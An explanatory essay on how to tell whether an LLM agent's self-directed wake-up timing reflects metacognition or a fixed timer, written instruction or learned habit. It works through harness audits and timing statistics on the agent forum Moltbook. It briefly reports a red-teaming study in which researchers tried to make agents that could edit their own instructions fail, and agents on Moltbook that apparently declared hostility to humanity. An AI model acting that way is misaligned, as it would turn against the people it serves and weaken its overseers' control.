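# How to test whether an LLM agent's self-directed scheduling reflects metacognition or a fixed pattern

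## What the claim is and what could explain an agent's schedule

A large language model produces text only when other software calls it. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can take many steps without a new human message. Some agents also set when they wake, how long they wait and when they stop. Their developers often describe this as self-regulation or metacognition, which in psychology means monitoring one's own mental state and using the result to control what one does. That description may be correct, but a timer or a line in the instructions can produce the same behaviour, so it takes deliberate testing to tell which explanation is right.

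Suppose a coding agent starts a build, in which a server compiles a program and runs its tests. The agent checks after 4 minutes, finds the build still running, and waits 40 minutes before checking again. It writes in its log that it judged a longer wait sensible. Most people would read this as a small act of self-management. The log entry seems to confirm that reading, but it is only more text from the model that chose the delay.

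The harness is the ordinary software around the model. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, it runs the model repeatedly, carries out the tool calls the model requests, and determines when the run ends. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines a loop as an agent repeating cycles of work until it meets a stop condition. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. Either of them can set the agent's schedule.

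A heartbeat is a timer in the harness that wakes the agent at regular intervals. The agent program OpenClaw has a heartbeat that fires every 30 minutes by default (OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation). Each time, it sends the model the same prompt, with instructions to read a checklist, follow it strictly and reply with a set acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. In a self-paced loop, the model chooses how long to wait after each round. Claude Code does this within limits of one minute and one hour (Anthropic's *scheduled tasks* documentation). The waits of 4 and 40 minutes would fit either a self-paced loop or a fixed rule in the harness that multiplies the wait by ten after every check.

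### Monitoring and control

Recent reviews of metacognition in language models start from a framework for human memory that Nelson and Narens (1990) set out in *Metamemory*. It splits cognition into an object level, where the work happens, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. Through monitoring, the meta-level receives information about how the work is going, and through control it can start, continue or end an action.

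Waking, carrying on and stopping are all control in this sense, which is probably why people so readily call schedulers metacognitive. But control alone provides no information about the object level, so Nelson and Narens treat monitoring as a logically separate component. They also describe two incomplete mechanisms. One sends commands but gets no feedback. A bare timer works this way, since it wakes the agent regardless of how the work is going. The other, which they call "spylike", receives information but can't change anything. Similarly, an agent that writes "I keep going in circles" and then sleeps for its usual half hour has at best monitored itself to no effect. A claim that scheduling reflects metacognition therefore requires both that something registers the agent's state and that the next wake time changes because of what it registered.

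Monitoring and control don't always go together in current models. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers much more readily than right ones, yet almost never asked for a hint before answering. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) draws from Nelson and Narens the practical lesson that monitoring becomes useful only when a system couples it to control.

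People also schedule themselves, and how well they do it helps set a reasonable standard for agents. Nelson and Narens report that learners who set their own study time spend longer on items they expect to find hard, although the link between these judgements and study time is far from perfect. In one experiment, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it with 100% accuracy, but they then recalled only 49%. It is unclear whether they misjudged their learning or lost interest, and Nelson and Narens wanted more work on motivation. Either way, the 49% doesn't show that the students were following a timetable. Bad timing in an agent is likewise weak evidence of a fixed pattern, because a system can monitor itself poorly and still act on the result.

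Nelson and Narens treated introspective reports as data to be explained rather than as direct evidence of how the mind works, much as a student of optics examines a telescope to find out where it distorts. The agent's note that a longer wait seemed sensible can be treated the same way. It may track whatever produced the 40-minute wait, or it may equally be the sort of sentence that usually follows a delay in the text the model learned from.

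### Five explanations for one schedule

At least five things could have produced the 40-minute wait, and the same five could explain the timing of any agent that seems to pace itself.

1. A timer. The harness holds a timetable or a rule for spacing its checks, and the model has no part in the timing.
2. A written instruction. The prompt says to look once early on and then leave the build alone for 40 minutes. The model does emit the number, but it is copying it.
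3. A habit learned in training. Nobody wrote the rule down. The model's training data contains many engineers who check once and then go to lunch, and a clock reading near noon or a context that looks like a build log is enough to bring the pattern out.
4. A response to the task or the world. After 4 minutes the progress bar stood at 10%, so about 36 minutes remained.
5. A response to the agent's own state. The agent registers that it is confident in its repair, or that it has little of its budget left for further checks, and it stretches the wait for that reason.

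A schedule reflects metacognition only if it responds to the agent's own state. An agent that times its wake-ups by a build's progress bar is adapting, which is what most users want from an agent that watches builds, but it isn't monitoring itself. A schedule can be very flexible without depending on anything inside the agent, which is easy to miss because people usually contrast a rigid timer with a flexible agent. The explanations can also combine, as when a heartbeat sets the longest possible gap between wake-ups and the progress bar determines their timing within that limit.

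Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) make the same distinction in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*. They propose five criteria for scoring an agent's whole run, two of which are relevant here. Adaptive interaction is the capacity to revise strategy after feedback within a session, for example by working out the type of error behind a failed call and trying something else instead of repeating the call. Metacognitive monitoring means tracking one's own reasoning, estimating the gaps in one's knowledge and using that estimate to regulate the run. They would test adaptive interaction by injecting errors into the output of the agent's tools, and metacognitive monitoring by posing unsolvable tasks, varying the difficulty and asking the agent to predict its own performance. They have defined the measurements but left the benchmark itself to later work, so there are no results yet.

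Much of the literature uses "metacognition" more loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found that researchers often use the word for plain reflection on an output followed by a revision. In response, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) asks of every finding what exactly the system monitors, how anyone knows, and whether the result controls what the system does next. These questions are also useful for evaluating a scheduler. *Simulating Human Cognition* (2026), for instance, presents a heartbeat-driven controller that picks the agent's next kind of thinking from its "internal state, task progress, and environmental context". That phrase covers responses to both the agent itself and the world, and only responses to the agent itself would count as metacognition.

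The line between the task and the agent's own state is sometimes blurred. A third failed repair in a row, for example, is a fact about both the code and the agent. A workable convention is to count anything about the agent's processing as its own state, such as how likely it is to be wrong, how much of its budget remains, or how full its context window is (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Under this convention, an agent that reads its remaining budget off a counter and slows down is monitoring itself, but only in a weak sense, because anyone with the same transcript could read the same counter. Better evidence would come from privileged access, meaning information the agent has about its own state that an observer with the same inputs and transcript lacks.

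### Who runs the loop

Even when a schedule follows the agent's state, people may have built the loop that makes it do so. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, a paper on self-improving agents, call metacognition intrinsic when the agent itself assesses its abilities, plans its learning and evaluates how the learning went, and extrinsic when a fixed loop that people designed does these jobs. Their definition of metacognitive learning covers both. They reviewed existing self-improving agents and found that these rely mostly on extrinsic metacognition.

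The position paper's case studies run from less to more intrinsic metacognition. STaR improves a language model by fine-tuning it on its own successful reasoning. The task order and the learning method both come from outside, and the agent never checks its own progress. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, tracks its skills and proposes its own next tasks, but its way of learning doesn't change. The simulated townspeople of Generative Agents reflect on what has happened to them, and the reflections shape their later plans. None of these cases is about timing, and a position paper that reads published systems through its own framework can't settle how common intrinsic or extrinsic metacognition is among schedulers. The cases do give some reason to suspect that when a loop looks self-managing, a programmer may have set its behavior in advance.

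Liu and van der Schaar consider whether reflection is still the agent's own when a person tells the agent to reflect, and the same question applies to scheduling. Since people set up every agent, their answer depends on who exercises control while the process runs. If a prompt reads "wait longer when you are unsure", the model still has to assess how unsure it is. If it does that and adjusts the wait, the loop is intrinsic even though a person asked for it. A harness could instead read the model's token probabilities (the odds it gave to each piece of text it produced) and compute the wait from them. That schedule depends on the model's state, so it is not a fixed pattern, but the programmer's code does the regulating and the model only supplies a signal. A claim of self-regulation can therefore be true of the agent as a whole but false of the model inside it, so anyone making the claim should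 specify which they mean.

### The objection that every policy is fixed

A sceptic can reject the distinction between fixed and self-regulated schedules because it seems empty. In an ordinary deployment, the model's weights do not change during a run, so one fixed function produces every schedule.

Theory backs the premise. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent as a function

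$$\lambda : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$$

from histories of actions and observations to probability distributions over the next action. They see no real distinction between an agent and a policy, and the definition takes in agents that learn as well as agents that don't. The "agent function" in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a mapping from everything the agent has perceived to what it does, is an earlier version of the idea. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby went further in 1962. As the online notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarise the argument, a system's organisation is the rule that takes its present states to its future states, and a self-organising system would have to change that rule. But if the change itself follows from the system's state, then a larger rule already covers it, and that rule stays put. Ashby concluded that there is really no such thing as self-organisation.

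A fixed function can still give different outputs for different inputs, so the contrast between metacognition and a fixed pattern depends on which inputs affect the schedule. A chiming clock and a thermostat both follow fixed rules, but only the thermostat's rule uses the temperature. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes a similar distinction between reactive and stateful policies. A reactive policy, like the thermostat's, maps the current observation to an action. A stateful policy acts on a summary of the system's condition, as when an autonomous car brakes according to its estimate of the vehicle's state. Here, a "fixed pattern" means a schedule that would have been the same whatever the agent's own state was.

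Abel and colleagues prove that any agent can be described, in infinitely many ways, as switching between other agents, and whether it ever stops switching depends on which set of other agents one picks. Labels such as "still learning" therefore depend on that choice. So does "self-regulating", and the remedy is to commit before testing to what counts as clock, instruction, task and self.

With those variables named, the question has an exact form. Take one model in one harness. Let $D$ be the delay until the next wake-up, $c$ the clock time, $i$ the instructions, $w$ the state of the task and the world as far as the agent can see it, and $s$ the agent's own state. The schedule depends on the agent's own state if, for some pair of states $s$ and $s'$,

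$$P(D \mid c, i, w, s) \neq P(D \mid c, i, w, s').$$

If the two sides are equal for every such pair, then any variation in the schedule comes from the clock, the instructions, the task or chance. To test this with the build, one would start many copies of the agent at the same hour with the same prompt and the same progress bar at 10%, then give half of them good grounds for confidence in their repair and the other half two conflicting theories of the bug. The wait depends on confidence if one group typically waits 40 minutes and the other 10, but not if both wait about 40. The test compares distributions because a model's output varies from run to run, so a single pair of runs proves little.

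In ordinary logs, $s$ rarely changes while $w$ stays constant, because hard tasks make agents less certain and also take longer. An experimenter therefore usually has to change $s$ on purpose. A language model computes its next output from its weights and the text in front of it, so identical text produces an identical internal state, apart from the randomness of sampling. To change $s$, the experimenter has to either alter text that bears on the agent's state without changing the task, or intervene directly on the model's internal activity.

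The inequality is necessary for metacognition but does not prove it. An agent with an overfull context window might produce a muddled reply that sets no delay, and the harness would then apply its default, about 20 minutes in Anthropic's self-paced loop. The agent's state has changed the schedule, but nothing has monitored that state. The change counts as metacognition only if the state affects the schedule through a signal that carries information about that state, which is the upward flow that Nelson and Narens described.

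None of these conditions mentions conscious experience. Liu and colleagues note a continuing debate over whether language models engage in metacognition or only simulate it, but add that metacognition can operate functionally in such systems and that consciousness is not necessarily a prerequisite. Upreti and colleagues also leave consciousness out of their criteria. For a schedule, one can mostly check whether the agent is only simulating metacognition. An agent that only imitates the language of self-assessment will keep writing that it judged a longer wait sensible, even when its confidence, budget and error rate have all changed and its delays have not.

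## What the timer, the written instructions and the model each decide

Anyone who can read an agent's harness and prompts can investigate two of the five explanations for its schedule, the timer and the written instructions, without running an experiment. They can list every decision that affects when the agent acts and note who or what makes it.

Product descriptions are a poor substitute for this list. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, opens by describing such agents as "deciding how and when to act across many sessions". Shortly afterwards, it explains that an always-on agent spends most of its time asleep and that the architecture around it controls when it wakes. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent woken by a timer may still decide to do nothing, but only the second directs an auditor to the surrounding architecture.

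### A short audit

Four questions cover most harnesses.

1. What fires the wake-up? It could be a timer, a person, an outside event such as a failed build, or a delay that the model requested earlier. The conversation may not show which. In the Hermes agent, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the heartbeat arrives as a plain user message, so a reader of the transcript alone could take a timer for a person.
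2. Which limits clip the model's choice? The scheduler that Docker supplies for agents rejects recurring intervals under one minute, because each firing typically costs a call to the model. Other harnesses quietly move the request to the nearest permitted value. A rejection leaves an error in the log, whereas clipping leaves a delay that looks like any other.
3. What happens when nobody chooses? Defaults often sit outside the settings file. An OpenClaw user, augmentedthinker, searched the main configuration file of one installation and found no heartbeat entry at all. The 30-minute default was in the documentation inside the installed package.
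4. Which text tells the model what to choose? This includes the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools, checklists and memory files. In Docker's own example, the developer writes "Every 15 minutes" in the agent's instructions, and the model then calls the scheduling tool with an interval of 15 minutes. The model did set the timer, but it copied the number.

For each text the auditor also needs the author and the date, since some agents can edit their own instructions.

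### Claude Code's self-paced loop

Claude Code enters its self-paced mode when a user asks it to repeat a prompt without giving an interval. After each round, the program prints the delay the model picked and the model's reason for it. Anthropic's documentation answers most of the questions in an audit.

| Timing decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the loop is self-paced | The user, by leaving out the interval |
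| Length of the next wait | The model |
| Shortest and longest wait | The harness: one minute and one hour |
| Wait when the model sets none | The harness: about 20 minutes, once |
| Small shifts in the wake-up time | The harness: up to 90 seconds early on the hour or half hour |
| A wake-up that falls due while the agent is busy | The harness: it holds the prompt until the current turn ends |
| End of the loop | The model, the user, or the harness after two rounds without a decision or after seven days |

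The limits alone can make a varied set of choices look like clockwork. If the model requests $r$ seconds, the wait before any small shifts is

$$D = \min(\max(r, 60),\ 3600).$$

Suppose that during a quiet night a model requests waits of 90, 120, 180 and 240 minutes, and the harness caps each wait at 60 minutes. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean) is about 0.37 for the requests and 0 for the actual waits. Someone who had only the wake times would see a perfect hourly timer, or perhaps an agent that chooses to check in every hour. Logging the requested delay from the model's tool call next to the time the wake-up fired would usually reveal the difference. But a model that has read about the one-hour limit may request exactly an hour where it would otherwise have requested three, and then only raising the limit would reveal the difference.

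The harness's 20-minute fallback can also look like the model's preference. A 20-minute gap may mean that the model didn't set a wake time, and the tool calls again show whether it did. Wake times alone give a partial check. The loop ends if the model sets nothing a second time, so two fallback waits can't occur in a row, and the fallback alone can't produce a long unbroken run of 20-minute gaps.

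The harness can also add irregularity that the model didn't intend. Agent Almanac's *choose-loop-wakeup-interval*, a third-party guide for agents that use this loop, warns that rounding to whole minutes can stretch a requested 60 seconds to about 120. Jobs on a fixed interval shift more, because Anthropic staggers them to keep many sessions from calling its servers at once. Most recurring jobs start late by up to half the gap between runs, to a maximum of 30 minutes, and an evenly spaced job is late by the same amount every time. In Anthropic's example, a job set for 7 and 37 minutes past the hour runs at 21 and 51 minutes past.

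Long turns matter more for the question of metacognition because they can make an agent's wake times vary with the difficulty of its work, even though neither the model nor the harness has monitored anything. A due prompt waits until the current turn ends, so an agent that takes a long turn on a difficult repair will start its next scheduled round late.

### The text behind the delay

Claude Code gives the model written instructions for choosing its delay. The software company Piebald extracts the prompts from Claude Code's compiled program after each release. For the version of 22 June 2026, Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* lists a 732-token passage on choosing the delay in relation to the five-minute life of the prompt cache. The cache stores conversation that has already been processed, which makes the next call to the model cheaper. According to Anthropic's caching documentation,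 entries expire after a period of inactivity, so if an agent sleeps too long, its whole context has to be processed and paid for again.

According to pjt222, in *Choose Loop Wakeup Interval*, this reasoning about cost reaches the model with the description of the wake-up tool. pjt222 calls the common instinct to wait about five minutes the worst choice, because the cache has just expired and the agent has gained hardly any extra sleep. Agent Almanac's version of the same guide recommends 60 to 270 seconds for active watching, 1,200 to 3,600 seconds for waits that outlast the cache, and 1,200 to 1,800 seconds when the agent is idle.

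A model that follows this advice will produce two clusters of waits, with none between four and a half minutes and 20 minutes. A billing rule causes this gap, so it is not evidence that the model shifts between an alert and a relaxed state. The idle range starts at 20 minutes, which is also the harness's fallback, so a 20-minute wait can come from either the advice or the fallback.

In the build example, the agent first waited 4 minutes (240 seconds) and then 40 minutes (2,400 seconds). Both waits fall within the recommended ranges, so the agent's judgement isn't needed to explain why it didn't check again after 10 or 15 minutes. The advice doesn't specify which range to use at a given moment. To choose one, the model has to decide whether anything is worth watching.

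The audit should also cover the printed reason. Piebald describes the same passage as covering how to write informative reasons, and Agent Almanac's checklist calls for a concrete reason of under 200 characters. The note "a longer wait seemed sensible" therefore fills a field that the model has to complete, whether or not the note is true.

In some loops the delay hardly matters. Piebald also lists a self-pacing prompt that instructs Claude to use event monitors as the main wake signals and timed delays as a fallback. Anthropic's documentation describes such a monitor as a background script that passes each line of output to the agent. If the agent watches a build this way, output from the monitor wakes it, and the 40-minute delay it chose only limits how long it waits if the script prints nothing.

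As with waking, a test needs to establish what decides when a run stops. In an ordinary self-paced loop, the model can end the run itself. Anthropic also offers a goal-based loop, in which a second model checks the user's condition each time Claude tries to stop and sends it back to work until the goal is met or the turns run out. A long run in this loop may look like persistence by the agent when the second model has overruled several of its attempts to stop.

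### OpenClaw and its checklist

OpenClaw agents have less choice over when they run. The harness wakes them by heartbeat or by cron, a standard scheduler that starts jobs at set times. They then follow a checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md.

One such file can produce several rhythms. *HEARTBEAT.md Example* (digitalknk) gives each task its own interval: 30 minutes for the inbox, one hour for a review of background work, two hours for the calendar and 24 hours for a system check. The harness includes only the tasks that are due. With a heartbeat every 30 minutes, the work review falls on every second wake-up, the calendar on every fourth and the system check on every forty-eighth. To an outside observer, the agent would seem to make quick checks most of the time and occasionally decide that it needs a thorough one.

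A daily rhythm can also come from the written instructions. In early January, the default prompt in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) included the line "Checkup sometimes on your human during (user local) day time." An agent that wrote to its owner only during the day could have been following that line. Later versions dropped it, as a copy of the documentation hosted by Builderforce shows, but the harness can also restrict heartbeats to set hours (08:00 to 24:00 in the sample setting). Auditors need the prompt and settings files from the dates of the log, because the defaults may have changed since then.

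An unusually easy case to audit is a study by Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, because they printed the files. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Cron woke each agent about every 20 minutes. A shared HEARTBEAT.md then told it to "do ALL of these steps in order", and there were seven:

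1. Check notifications and reply to comments.
2. Read the feed and find three interesting posts.
3. Comment on posts.
4. Upvote whatever it finds interesting.
5. Follow agents it has upvoted several times.
6. Write a post, "if inspired".
7. Save the time of the check to memory.

The timer determined when the agents woke, and the checklist determined the order of their work. The model chose which posts to answer and whether to write one of its own, though the instructions influenced these choices too, since one agent's personality file told it to speak rarely. Wilson and colleagues were studying personality and never claimed that the agents scheduled themselves, but their results show how much can vary while the timer stays the same. Average length ranged from 9 words per post or comment for the terse agent to 261 for one with an explaining personality. Differences in behavior between agents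 are therefore not evidence that the agents control their own time.

The log would still not be perfectly even. A wake-up every 20 minutes gives 504 sessions in a week, but Wilson and colleagues report about 400 per agent. Some sessions hit server or rate limits, and the team restarted these by hand, occasionally changing the frequency to keep the totals on target. An analyst who didn't know about these restarts might well attribute the resulting gaps and bursts to the agents.

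*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes the agents across Moltbook as having "delegated agency", meaning that people write files specifying posting rules and patterns of engagement, and automated systems carry them out.

An OpenClaw agent could take over some of this work from its owner. If it may edit its own HEARTBEAT.md, it can write itself a to-do list, and the timer will then wake it to continue. It can also create cron jobs. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents this freedom for two weeks while twenty researchers interacted with them and tried to make them fail. Six agents ran on two servers, four using Kimi K2.5 as their model and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could change any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

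The agents very rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue goals on their own. Instead, they tended to ask their human operators for detailed instructions, and one agent, Ash, did so even after its operators had told it to act autonomously. Shapira and colleagues compare getting autonomous behaviour out of such agents to traditional programming, with natural language in place of code.

Faulty software weakens this result. Heartbeats and cron jobs were buggy during the study, so scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people sometimes woke an agent by hand with a message such as "check email". The team upgraded OpenClaw partway through, on 10 February, which fixed part of the problem. Since repairing their setup, they have not seen agents schedule their own work without explicit instructions, so the bugs are probably not the whole explanation. The models are also several releases old.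 According to Anthropic's guide of November 2026, the latest ones have better judgement about when to check in with a user, so a repeat of the study might turn out differently.

Asking a human could be a sign of metacognition if the agent asked because it had recognised that a task was beyond it. Shapira and colleagues judge that their agents lacked the self-model needed to recognise this reliably. An auditor has to look for calls to the scheduling tool, because its presence alone doesn't show much about who does the scheduling.

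### An agent's account of its own timetable

Some agents describe their own scheduling. *How I Manage My Own Schedule* (Bob, 2026) is a blog post by an agent built on the software framework gptme. According to its title and summary, the agent sees, edits and reasons about its own run schedule. The body of the post also describes the scheduling machinery in enough detail for the audit.

Timers in the computer's operating system start the sessions at intervals from 30 minutes to four hours. Bob contributed tools to display the timers and to switch all of them between four presets (active, normal, quiet and sleep). Either Bob or its creator, Erik, can switch presets, but the results listed at the end of the post mention only Erik doing so. To credit Bob with managing the schedule, one would want a command history showing who changed the preset and what had happened just before. The suggested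 uses for the quiet preset are weekends, low-priority periods and saving quota. Only saving quota relates to the agent's own state, and any observer could read the remaining quota from a counter.

The post presents its "most interesting piece" as the agent reasoning about its schedule. The piece is a change to the program that selects tasks. If a monitoring session is less than 30 minutes away, the program halves the score of any GitHub task, because the session will handle that work anyway. In the timetable the post displays, monitoring runs every 30 minutes, so the next session is practically always less than 30 minutes away and the rule has the same effect as a constant penalty. The rule responds to the schedule only under the quiet preset, where monitoring runs every two hours and the condition holds about a quarter of the time. Under both settings, the rule changes what the agent works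 on but not when it wakes up.

The post isn't dishonest, since it includes the facts that correct its headline. But a reader who took "I manage my schedule" as a finding would credit the model with scheduling done by a timer, a preset and one line of arithmetic.

### What the files leave open

The audit can settle whether the timer explains the agent's schedule. If the model has no way to change the next wake-up, its confidence or remaining budget can't affect that time through any decision it makes, so the timing isn't self-regulated, even if its messages sound reflective. This applies to when Wilson and colleagues' agents wake up, but not to what an agent does once awake.

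A written instruction is nearly as easy to identify as the source of a delay when it gives the same number that appears in the log, as in Docker's 15-minute example. If doubt remains, one can edit the number and see whether the delays change to match. When the instruction gives a range, as in Claude Code, it accounts for the upper and lower limits and the gap in the middle, but not for the choice among the remaining values. If an agent can rewrite its own checklist, the instruction may record an earlier decision by the model. The version history shows who wrote the line, but not why.

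The audit cannot test the other three explanations: a trained habit, a response to the task and a response to the agent's own state. Settings files do not list the habits a model picked up in training. They show what information the harness passes to the model, such as a progress bar or a token counter, but not which of it the model used. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude chooses the delay based on what it observed, with short waits while a build is finishing and longer ones when nothing is pending. That is a response to the task, which is a more modest claim than self-regulation.

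## What a record of activity times can show

Outsiders rarely see an agent's prompts or harness, and often have only a public list of when it acted. They can still draw a few firm conclusions from that list. If an account submits two long comments within a millisecond of each other, software sent them. If it posts at the same minute of every hour for a week, either a timer wakes it or the model keeps requesting the same delay. Researchers have also used activity times to judge whether agents act on their own, but that inference is much weaker.

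Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, because its posts have public timestamps and many of its agents run on OpenClaw's heartbeat.

### Measuring regularity

The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, or CoV. For $n$ intervals $x_1, \dots, x_n$ between successive actions, with mean $\bar{x}$,

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{1}{\bar{x}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \bar{x})^2}.$$

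Suppose an agent posts at midnight, 04:00, 08:00, noon and midnight again. The intervals are 4, 4, 4 and 12 hours, with a mean of 6. They differ from the mean by −2, −2, −2 and 6, and the squares of these differences average 12. The standard deviation is about 3.46 hours, and dividing it by the mean gives a CoV of about 0.58. Some programs divide the sum of the squares by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which gives a CoV of 0.67, so the choice of formula matters when the record is short.

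The coefficient of variation (CoV) is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean, so it can be used to compare an agent that posts every few minutes with one that posts twice a day. But the CoV doesn't depend on the order of the intervals or on anything that happened during them, so a high value doesn't rule out a fixed timetable. For example, an agent that posts at 09:00, 09:10 and 09:20 every day is easy to predict after two days, yet its repeating intervals of 10, 10 and 1,420 minutes give a CoV of about 1.4.

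### Reading the CoV on Moltbook

In Moltbook's first days, agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity, and the story spread worldwide. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the CoV to ask how much of this behavior came from agents without human prompting. Li reasoned that an OpenClaw agent running on its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person prompting it by hand would disrupt that pattern.

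Li's full dataset covers fourteen days, 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents. Only 9,838 agents had the five posts Li required for a stable estimate. Of these, 15.3% had a CoV below 0.5, which Li read as autonomous, and 54.8% had a CoV above 1.0, which Li read as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between.

Li uses "autonomous" to mean that the agent followed its timer and no person stepped in. In a test for metacognition, following the timer is the fixed pattern. Li's scale has no band for an agent that chose its own times, and such an agent would probably be classed as mixed or human-influenced. Li's question about people and software was reasonable, but a reader who takes "autonomous" to mean "self-regulating" would mistake a fixed pattern for metacognition.

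Even for Li's own question, the evidence that the CoV detects human involvement is weak. Li acknowledges having no posts known to be human-prompted or unprompted against which to check the labels. The analysis of the first ten days relied on agreement with other signs of human involvement, such as promotional content and owners whose Twitter accounts had no followers. In the full dataset that agreement almost disappears. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, is 0.04 for both content and ownership. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different aspects of behaviour, but it could equally mean that the CoV doesn't measure human involvement.

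Li treats the Moltbook shutdown as the main validation. The site went offline after a security breach on 31 January, for about 44 hours by Li's account, and owners had to log their agents in again by hand when it returned. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

The 36.9% matches the ten-day data, in which 2,877 of 7,807 authors had a CoV above 1.0. In the full dataset the overall share is 54.8%. Using that figure would cut the difference from 51 percentage points to 33, although the 87.7% would need recalculating too. The overall share may be higher in the full dataset partly because the ten-day analysis included authors with three posts. Three posts give only two intervals, and under the formula above the CoV of two intervals can't exceed 1. The share that counts as autonomous also varied across Li's sliding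 windows, from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% after the restart.

The shutdown may also have created some of the irregularity. An agent that posts exactly every 4 hours would have a CoV of about 1.5, well inside the human-influenced band, if its record contained twelve such intervals and one gap of 44 hours. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second, so the long gap presumably stayed in. Agents that posted before the shutdown and came straight back have that gap in their records, whereas agents that joined later or never returned do not.

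A restart that needs manual logins can't validate much, because people had to log in the timer-driven agents too, so the order of return depends largely on how quickly each owner noticed. At most, the result links irregular posting to attentive owners, and an attentive owner may still leave the timing to the agent. Li also interprets the reset in two ways that would predict opposite orders of return. In one passage, the reset holds back the timer-driven agents until their owners act. In another, it disrupts human prompting and so reveals what continues without people.

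It isn't clear that the site was fully down. Li puts the outage between 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, nearly 68 hours, but also counts 101 comments from four prolific accounts on 2 February. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, used a separate archive that is missing comments for 41.7 hours but has 38,166 posts dated within that gap. Its comments resume early on 2 February, more than a day before Li's restart time. Eziz suspects that the archive failed to collect comments, not that the platform stopped, but has no server logs to confirm this.

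Li's timestamps are much better evidence that one operator ran those same four accounts. The four wrote 32.4% of all comments in the first ten days, and when two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. One operator running a script could easily produce this pattern, while independent agents would be unlikely to produce it by chance. The inference works because it compares accounts with each other instead of guessing what is behind a single account from the rhythm of its activity.

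### What a coin flip does to the CoV

An agent that wakes on a perfect timer can still post irregularly, because it may wake up and decide not to post. Suppose the timer fires every $T$ hours and the agent posts at each wake-up with the same probability $p$, regardless of what it did before. Let $K$ be the number of wake-ups from one post to the next. Then

$$P(K = k) = (1-p)^{k-1}p, \qquad E[K] = \frac{1}{p}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(K) = \frac{1-p}{p^2}.$$

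The interval between posts is $TK$, so

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{T\sqrt{1-p}\,/\,p}{T/p} = \sqrt{1-p}.$$

The CoV doesn't depend on the length of the heartbeat. It is 0.71 at $p = 0.5$ and falls below 0.5 only if $p$ is above 0.75. An agent that posts at half its wake-ups therefore falls outside Li's autonomous band, whether it considered each decision carefully or effectively flipped a coin.

These are long-run values, and five posts give only four intervals. If $p$ is 0.5, the chance that all four intervals are equal is $\sum_{k \ge 1} (2^{-k})^4 = 1/15$. About one coin-flipping agent in fifteen would therefore get a CoV of exactly 0, the same as an agent that posts on a perfect timer.

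With a constant $p$, the CoV never goes above 1. It goes above 1 if the agent's actions come in clusters, but clusters don't require a person either. The table lists five schedules that software could run without a person.

| How the software times its actions | Long-run CoV | Band under Li's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| One post at every heartbeat | 0 | Autonomous |
| A post at half the heartbeats, at random | 0.71 | Mixed |
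| Posts at 09:00, 09:10 and 09:20 every day | 1.4 | Human-influenced |
| Five comments, ten seconds apart, at every 30-minute heartbeat | 1.9 | Human-influenced |
| A post at the next heartbeat nine times in ten, otherwise at the twentieth | 2.0 | Human-influenced |

Li counted only posts, partly to exclude bursts of comments like those in the fourth row. The last row could describe an agent that goes quiet when its budget runs low, but a random number generator with the same odds would also score 2.0. Developers can also produce irregularity by training a scheduler to match the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of a chosen routine.

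Real agents on Moltbook do have high CoVs. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 days of activity and examines the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end. It counts posts and comments together and classifies an agent as irregular if its CoV is 0.7 or more. By that standard, 99 of the 100 were irregular, most by a wide margin. The median interval was under four minutes for these agents and under one minute for many. The busiest agent took 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. No person types that fast, so these agents were automated even though their timing was irregular.

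Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that such bursts are incompatible with deliberate participation, which seems too strong. A timestamp records when the site received a comment, and a harness can collect several replies that the model wrote one after another and send them together. The burst shows that software submitted the comments, but not how the model decided to write them.

In *Autoreflection*, a philosopher's study of how Moltbook agents describe their own workings, Lewis (2026) accepts that regular timing is a good sign of automation across a population but denies that irregular timing rules it out: "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." An agent can act off-cycle because someone mentioned it, the site limited its requests and it retried, a laptop shut down, or its owner ran out of tokens. It can also choose not to post. One agent that Lewis studied, eudaemon_0,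 left 6,224 comments in eleven days, 48% of them less than five seconds after the previous one.

Other timing methods give different results from the CoV about which accounts people run. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a study of whether Moltbook agents come to resemble their owners, needed to exclude accounts that people might be operating by hand. A CoV above 1.0 flagged 2,142 of its 10,659 agents, about half of the 4,197 that had enough posts for the calculation. A second method flagged the 942 agents that met at least three of four conditions: few posts at night, long silences, very uneven hourly counts and activity concentrated at weekends.

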